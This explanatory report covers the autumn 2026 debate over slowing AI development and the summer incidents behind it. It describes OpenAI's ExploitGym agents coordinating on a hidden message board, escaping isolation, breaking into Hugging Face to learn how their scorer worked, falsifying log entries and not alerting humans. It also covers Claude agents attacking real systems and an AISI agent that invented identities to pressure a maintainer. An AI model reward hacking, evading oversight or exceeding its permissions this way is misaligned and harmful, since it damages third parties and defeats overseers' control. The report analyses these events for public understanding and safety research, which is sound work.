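# The September 2026 Warnings About AI Agents and the Call to Slow AI Development

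## What AI developers said in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several companies that build the world's most powerful artificial intelligence said publicly that the industry should improve its systems more slowly, though they did not all agree to the same thing and some agreed to very little. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, made the call on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which described a worry that within 6 to 12 months a large group of AI programs working together could take over the internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Elon Musk of xAI agreed the same day that AI development should slow. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft followed on 13 September.

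### The terms of the debate

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, with little or no human direction. It can search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Many software engineers already use agents, and NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples. A swarm is many agents that communicate and divide work among themselves.

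A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier company is a company that builds such models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a frontier model in September 2026. A model may lose this status within a year as more capable ones are released.

A model's capabilities are what it is able to do. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a model tends to pursue and what its developers or users intend, and alignment research tries to remove that mismatch. A model can be good at breaking into computers but never do so unasked, or it can try to break in and fail. Amodei's warning concerns agents that are both able and inclined to do damage.

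### From a resignation to an essay

Staff at the AI companies had been discussing a slowdown for months. In a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in case the world came to need them. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for an industry slowdown, as Constantin reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

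On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more intelligent than any human. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report from two days later, put the audience for his posts at 100 million people. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reported that the first post alone had 172 million views by 17 September.

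*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it a sham. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reported his comparison of his two employers. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic understood them but raced anyway, believing that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies but less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

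He also said that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they soften for the press, a claim outsiders cannot check. Within about a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was making every effort but still lacked "a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

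Hubinger's estimate was widely reported, sometimes without its context. It was a personal view and not a company estimate, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* pointed out, and Hubinger called the risk from current models low. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he was concerned about superintelligence that arises through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which in turn speeds up the next round. The New Indian Express attributed a 10% estimate to Coxon, though the post that other outlets quote is Hubinger's. The same report notes that no widely accepted estimate exists, and that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which drew on more than 100 independent experts, found the likelihood and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". The figure is therefore good evidence that a well-placed specialist takes extinction seriously,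 but weak evidence of how likely it is.

Lawmakers from both American parties responded to Coxon's posts, and by the end of the week outlets beyond the trade press were covering the subject. Amodei's essay appeared that Saturday. He wrote that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

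Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with lasting access much like an employee's. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, but not to slowing down alone. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises about pace, but they do not slow a training run. Amodei left limits on pace to joint action, some of which he thought would need government help to be legal.

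### How much each executive endorsed

Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) compared the positions of Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis and found that each had proposed something different.

Altman came closest to Amodei's position. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote on 12 September. He called Amodei's first step, independent evaluators with employee-like access, "a great idea, and we will do the same". The next day he wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements, but that companies need not wait for legislation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. This is closer to Amodei's view than The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* suggests. That article contrasts Altman's statement with Amodei's request for antitrust waivers, but Amodei also says that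 companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while laws are on their way, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His legal worry was about some of the stronger forms of coordination.

Altman also said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe to carry out, before certain runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities significantly. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* describes this as a shift in attention from finished models to models still in development. It also reports that Altman named two dangers, loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person, country or company, including an AI company.

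Musk wrote "Dario is right" without saying what about. Days before, according to Infobae, he had dismissed Coxon's resignation as staged. He gave some idea of what he meant in two further posts. In one, he reshared a July interview in which he proposed that competitors review one another's models before release, as Sharma noted in *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). In the other, he said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to a paraphrase in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei, by contrast, wanted the capabilities themselves to grow more slowly. A delayed release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, in which one of the models was still in internal testing at OpenAI.

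Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through". Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* prints his full post, which goes on to describe his own July proposal. He wants the United States to set up a standards body that the industry pays for and the federal government oversees. It would examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release and could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. This overlaps somewhat with Amodei's second step. Hassabis made no promise on the first step, which would put observers inside the company rather than in an outside body like the one he proposes.

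Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that the company welcomed the "deliberate pacing needed to get alignment right" and "ideas like 'embedded evaluators'", but he did not offer to admit evaluators to Microsoft. In much of the post, which Hindustan Times' *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’* quotes at length, he wrote about wanting to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI", let open-source models thrive beside closed ones, and keep control away from "a handful of entities". He also announced a code of conduct for the models Microsoft builds itself and said it would be open for public comment.

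Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, defended Amodei's call to slow AI development against the charge that its backers were serving themselves. "I don't think it's self-interested," he told CNBC on 18 September. "I actually think it's responsible." Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* reports that he also supported regulation. In the same week he published an essay that attacked Amodei's company, Anthropic, for training Claude on a document that treats the model's consciousness and welfare as open questions. He argued that an AI that believes it has rights will be harder to switch off. Business Today's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic’s AI consciousness training could have ‘disastrous’ impact* quotes his demand that companies remove such speculation from their training material.

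Of the five, only Altman promised to do something that Amodei had asked for. Outside this group, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta expressed what The Information's *Is Anthropic Making Claude Too Human to Control?* called "subtle disagreement". On the Sunday, President Trump rejected slowing down, saying the United States must keep its lead over China. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the executives had not gone far enough. In a post that The Tribune's *Direction is correct* reproduces, he compared them to drivers who ease off the accelerator on the way to a cliff, and demanded a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

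### The headlines and the text

In the forecast that made the news, a single sentence of the essay, Amodei worried that "such a swarm could be capable" of seizing the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. It would do so through a persistent botnet, a network of computers that an intruder controls without their owners' consent. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

This is one executive's stated worry, and the sentence includes no probability. "Such a swarm" refers to the previous sentence, where Amodei imagines agents about as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. The forecast also depends on "the accelerating rate of AI capability development". If capabilities grow more slowly, as Amodei urges in the essay, the date would be later. "Could be capable" describes what agents would be able to do, not whether any would do it.

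Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quoted the whole sentence, but the summary above the article described swarms taking over the internet "as soon as six months from now". Six months is the early end of the range, which runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027 when counted from the essay's date. In early December 2026, that period had not yet begun. The New Indian Express was closer to the original, describing a swarm that "might be able to" take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Other reports misreported the event behind the forecast. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was the victim of a break-in.

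The warnings that week concerned different harms, though they were easy to confuse. Hubinger warned of human extinction within a decade, while Amodei's sentence is about a botnet and economic damage within a year, a nearer and much smaller harm. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but added that the chance of disaster was very low if the industry took the right path.

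Berkowitz called for an "immediate slowdown". Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", and added that progress would still seem fast. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Altman wrote, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'", and said that development should only be slower "than it otherwise could be".

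Nobody outside OpenAI can observe how fast it could otherwise have gone, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has kept a promise in this form. A company that kept it might train fewer models, test them for longer, or release them later. Amodei published a second essay on the subject in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. By early December, nearly three months of the companies' conduct could be compared with their September statements. The value of a slowdown depends on whether the forecast is accurate, and the best evidence on that is what the agents had already done over the summer.

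## The summer's incidents and what they show about agents

The attack that helped to convince Amodei began in July 2026 as an OpenAI test of how well several of its models could break into software. Hundreds of the agents under test broke into Hugging Face instead, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The same day, three outside researchers whom OpenAI had allowed to read the agents' records published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

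### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw can't be used to retrieve the flag. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs have this problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

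Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each was supposed to work alone and without the internet. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on an internal software service that other agents could reach. Others found it and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

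The agents got past their isolation through flaws in shared software, some of them previously unknown. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and keys to other parts of its systems. OpenAI reports that they took only a limited amount of private data, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes the damage from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as limited.

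Wijk and colleagues found that most of the attacking agents hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks. Fortune (2026) reported this in late July and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting their flags on 9 July.

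The agents divided the work among themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own task, or ended their own run early, to gather information for the rest. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsified entries, apparently experiments, in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents often failed to coordinate, overwriting one another's files and ignoring requests to wait.

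The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked and often noted that Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one wrote. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was spreading, and that over 90% of them quickly joined. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had no way to do it. A few agents refused to take part. One agent, which had probably joined the hacking itself, forbade another to email a real researcher because it considered this manipulation.

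OpenAI learned what its agents had done only after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, which by then had also gained full control of one of its research clusters (groups of linked computers).

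### How much the outside review can establish

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two because the company invited them back twice to look at more data. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from the last week of that period.

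The agreement listed seven questions and excluded several other important ones. The investigators did not examine how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

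The three investigators had six days to go through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not read them all in that time, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Mother Jones reported that one investigator half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation". GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but were not confident that they would have noticed.

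The number of messages comes from a copy of the board itself and depends little on a model's judgment. The agents' motives are less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, but it also labeled 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, and nobody checked the labels in detail. OpenAI's account gives weight to both motives. The evidence that the agents knew they were out of bounds is stronger, because both accounts quote agents writing that they were.

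### Incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. The company found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations, as it reported on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment had left them with access.

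The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized a real company's systems in all four of its runs and kept attacking. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a piece of malicious code would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but it again concluded that everything was simulated and published the code, which ran on fifteen real systems. The newest model, an internal research model, stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic noted that newer models seemed to respond better, but six runs under different conditions can't establish a trend.

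The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several human identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine runs were not independent, however, because later agents found and reused accounts left by an earlier one.

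The institute's rate is far higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006, but the two organizations counted different things. Anthropic looked for break-ins to real systems, while the institute recorded any action beyond the limits of the test. Neither figure is much help in estimating how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use.

Meta then disclosed an incident much like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to UKTN's *Rogue AIs are wreaking havoc, what is going on?* Another OpenAI case became public in early September. In the spring, agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving their tasks. Some posed as one of its administrators. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) added that OpenAI seemed to have known for months without disclosing it.

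In May, before these cases, METR published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The behavior is therefore not limited to one company or one summer, though the count does not show how common it is.

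### Misaligned agents or careless engineering

On one reading, the agents were misaligned and worked together toward goals that nobody had given them. OpenAI had assigned them separate tasks, but they collectively pursued passwords, computing resources and access to other systems because these might be useful to members of the group. Many agents shared what they found even though this did not help with their own tasks. According to Mother Jones, David Rein of METR, who did not take part in the investigation, wrote that OpenAI had "a complex mini-society of AIs living in its infrastructure".

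Critics of this account object first to the word "rogue". Techdirt called it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides more important issues. Ahmed (2026), an editor at Fortune, argued that "going rogue" had become a way of explaining the failings of models that acted beyond limits their makers should have set. On this reading, the companies set powerful hacking tools to work on impossible problems, turned off the protections that customers get, and monitored them too little.

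Much of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI's own record. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service that hosted an earlier board, but the people who handled the outage did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company's technical report as a record of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, although that version was tuned with hindsight.

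These failures explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why the agents tried. An agent can be misaligned without malice or a plan against humanity. If it writes that a break-in is unauthorized and then takes part in it, it is misaligned whether or not anyone is monitoring it.

The critics have a stronger case against the word "rogue", which suggests an agent with a lasting purpose of its own. There is little evidence of that. The investigators found that the agents often reasoned about getting around automated checks but only rarely about hiding from people. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the runs ended. However, the investigators' search was imperfect, and they could not rule out a few more serious cases.

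After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The tendency therefore depends heavily on the setting, and the July tests reveal little about how the same model would treat a customer. This seems to offer only limited support for the engineering explanation, because the instructions suppressed a tendency the model already had and did not block it from acting on that tendency. Even a hundredth of the original rate may still be unsafe when a company launches tens of thousands of agents at a time, since one agent was enough to start the message board.

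The companies have moved toward a mixed explanation. On 30 July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: a readiness to reason their way to convenient conclusions and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. OpenAI concluded that its breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. A company that sells models would presumably rather blame a badly configured test than its own product, which makes these admissions more credible.

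### An agent that breaks rules only to pass its test

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been close to a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to pass its test. According to its instructions, it may use only one named flaw, and any other method will fail. The flaw turns out to be useless, so the agent obtains the answer another way. It expects the scorer to reject that answer, so it breaks into another company's servers to find out how the scorer works. It has no plans beyond the end of its run.

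The agent was misaligned, even though it was only pursuing a high score. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, so someone could argue that the agent had no aim except the one its developer gave it, and that the people who set it an impossible task in a poorly isolated environment are responsible for what followed. But OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could exploit software, and the score was only a way of measuring that. The agent ruined the measurement and broke into a third party's computers to get the score. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward by a route that the people who set the task did not intend.

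Both sides can accept this description of the agent, but they disagree about what it would do next. If impossible tasks caused its misbehavior, the agent should behave well once it has a task it can solve or permission to give up. If training made it generally willing to break rules for a score, it should also cheat when honest work would succeed, and in settings that have nothing to do with hacking.

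In several of the AISI runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still did things it wasn't permitted to do. This suggests that impossible tasks don't explain all of the misconduct, but there were few runs, most of the misconduct came from one model, and the institute could not tell when the agent was treating its surroundings as fictional.

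In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which models had cheated or could have. It then placed the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another AI system faking every tool's response. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside companies. In tests unrelated to hacking, it gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on a version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

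All of these models faced the same simulated situation, so the situation alone cannot explain the difference. Training on flawed exercises can make a model broadly willing to do harm for a score. This is misalignment caused by careless engineering before the test. Similarly, OpenAI found in its records that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model behind the attack, and that the training rewarded it. The parallel is suggestive, but Anthropic's experiment cannot show what happened inside another company's model. Anthropic also had reason to welcome a result that reflected well on its own training, but its ordinary models had broken into three organizations.

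The cooperation among OpenAI's agents is harder to explain this way, because an agent trying only to pass has no reason to risk its own result for others. Some agents that took this risk had reasoned that the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. OpenAI suspects that the agents picked up the habit of communicating from exercises that train models to work in teams. They may also have treated one another's messages as orders. One agent stopped because it judged an action unauthorized, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

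Experiments could distinguish loyalty to the group from obedience to anything that looks like an instruction. Researchers could plant a message telling agents to stop and see whether it works as well as "GO" did. They could provide an obvious way to report a problem to a human and count how many agents use it. They could also tell the agents truthfully that the scorer will accept any correct flag. If the agents then hand in their answers and leave other companies alone, the narrow motive explains most of what happened. OpenAI's hundredfold figure needs similar tests to show whether the new instructions or the new software made the difference.

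According to The Decoder, METR has asked that investigators be able to run the models involved and, ideally, remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. The three investigators at OpenAI could do neither with the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had encrypted the model after the incident and told them its own researchers could not use it either.

Until someone runs such tests, companies have to decide how much to spend on containing agents and how much on changing what the agents try to do. OpenAI has since tightened its test environments and paused some of its training. Cotra now forecasts that agents could maintain a hidden foothold inside an AI company within six months. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she called a sole focus on containment a "losing battle", arguing that agents with the same motives will keep looking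 for holes and will be much better at finding them in six months.

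## Could agents take over the internet within a year?

Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the damage to keep growing after that if AI became more powerful without guardrails. A literal takeover is very unlikely in the time he gave. It is more plausible that agents could build a very large botnet that defenders struggle to remove, and tests published in the autumn added evidence that they could.

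### What taking over the internet could mean

The "bots" in a botnet are the machines an intruder has captured, such as laptops, security cameras or televisions. They are not AI agents, although the Associated Press story *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (ETV Bharat, 2026) described a botnet as a network of AI bots. In Amodei's scenario, AI agents replace the human intruder. A botnet is persistent if it keeps working after owners restart their devices and after defenders clean some of them or shut down the servers that send it commands.

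"Take over" is harder to define. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) quoted Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, who thought it more useful to ask what the phrase "means operationally". It could mean that agents control a large share of connected devices, that they disable services everyone else depends on, or that nobody can remove them.

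Past cases show that one of these can happen without the others. Mirai, a 2016 botnet of home routers and cameras, controlled only a tiny fraction of the world's devices. Its operators aimed it at Sony's PlayStation Network. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* recounts how they also overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people in the United States and Europe lost access to Amazon, PayPal and Twitter. Conficker, a program that spread among Windows computers from late 2008, stayed on large numbers of machines for years, but its operators did little with them. In 2024 a security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world without any intruder being involved.

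A swarm would also have trouble disabling the internet's core services while keeping control of its botnet. It needs a working network to send orders, so without those services it would lose contact with most of its devices. Amodei's words "entire" and "persistent" suggest that he mainly meant taking over devices and keeping control of them.

### The forecast beside past attacks

Industry estimates put the number of connected devices at very roughly 20 billion. Estimates of Conficker's peak range from several million computers to about 15 million, and 10 million is a reasonable middle figure. Mirai peaked at about 600,000 devices. A later botnet was closer to Conficker's size. TechSpot's *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* reports that Google told a US court it had dismantled this network, which grew from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023 to more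 than 10 million.

| Botnet | Devices at its peak | How many times larger a botnet with a tenth of all devices would be | How many times larger a botnet with all devices would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | about 10 million | 200 | 2,000 |
| Mirai | about 600,000 | 3,300 | 33,000 |
| Android TV botnet | over 10 million | up to 200 | up to 2,000 |

The forecast of damage is less extreme. NotPetya, commonly called the costliest cyberattack in history, caused about $10 billion in damage, according to the White House. Russian military intelligence released the destructive program in Ukraine in 2017, and it spread to shipping, drug and food companies in many countries. "Hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, which is 20 times NotPetya's total.

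NotPetya reached far fewer machines than Conficker but did enormous harm because large companies could not operate without the machines it wiped. A swarm could therefore do much of the damage Amodei described without taking over the internet. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Similarly, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, is less worried in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* about a takeover of the whole internet than about an out-of-control AI system causing an industrial disaster.

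### How quickly agents are getting better at breaking in

Sabin noted that Amodei gave few specifics about how a takeover would unfold. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that people who make such predictions don't show their work. The missing steps are fairly easy to reconstruct. Within a year, agents must become capable enough and be able to seize machines across the internet, and defenders, who also have AI, must be unable to remove them. Those conditions would make Amodei's sentence true, because it is about what a swarm could do. For a takeover to happen, stronger models must also be about as misaligned as July's, and some of them must act on that misalignment outside a laboratory test.

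The evidence is strongest for the growth in capabilities. In 2025 Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five frontier models for the abilities an AI system would need to copy itself and survive without human help. They found no credible threat of self-replication, but the models succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving rapidly.

AISI, the British government's testing institute, estimates the length of hacking tasks a model can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At the February rate, agents could handle tasks 2.4 times as long after six months and 5.9 times as long after twelve. Two models released in the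 spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than this trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether their results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for agents to attack. In the spring, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a range called The Last Ones, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

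On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and a cost of $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours, which may refer to the fastest run.

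The test differed from a surprise attack on a real company in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no person or AI system responding to the intrusion. A configuration error also gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks, did not rely on cloud services. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. AISI called its findings a floor because the agents might do better with larger budgets, better supporting software or human help.

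This is strong evidence that agents had become much better at breaking in less than five months after the July attack, but it is little evidence of whether they could keep control afterward. The agents in Zero Energy only had to obtain an administrator's credentials to succeed, and nobody then tried to remove them. A botnet's operators have to keep control of many machines while the machines' owners and internet providers try to take them back.

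### Seizing machines on that scale

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that the internet's variety protects it. He told CBS News that there is "no central switch to flip" because its many networks run different software on equipment from different manufacturers. A flaw in one brand of router does not let an intruder into other brands.

The variety of devices offers less protection if agents can easily adapt to each new one. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a well-known study of Mirai, told Engadget that Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but its makers had to adapt it to each type of chip. AI might do that work for attackers. Bailey expected this to change the economics between attackers and defenders without producing a new kind of attack, and he did not think anyone had yet demonstrated it convincingly.

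Agents also need far more computing power than ordinary malicious software. John Thickstun of Cornell University said in ETV Bharat that the smartest current models need huge data centers to run, and that few computers could host them. This limits how many agents can run at once, but not how many devices they can control, because a hijacked device, such as a television, can follow commands without running an AI model. A few servers can control a conventional botnet of millions of devices. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a few thousand agents in a data center might in principle direct a very large botnet.

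However, someone owns the data center and can switch the agents off. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that the need for computing power was "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that sells access to a model can watch for suspicious activity and cut off the customers responsible. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without permission, but they still have to pay for computers or steal time on them.

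Open-weight models are also getting better. Haigh cited AISI's finding that they trail the frontier by four to six months and expected them to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027, possibly within Amodei's window. When AISI found earlier in the year that the gap had narrowed, it warned that this did not show whether open models would match the frontier's most recent jumps. A swarm faces a trade-off because the most capable models run in places where someone can shut them down, while models small enough to run on captured household devices are much weaker.

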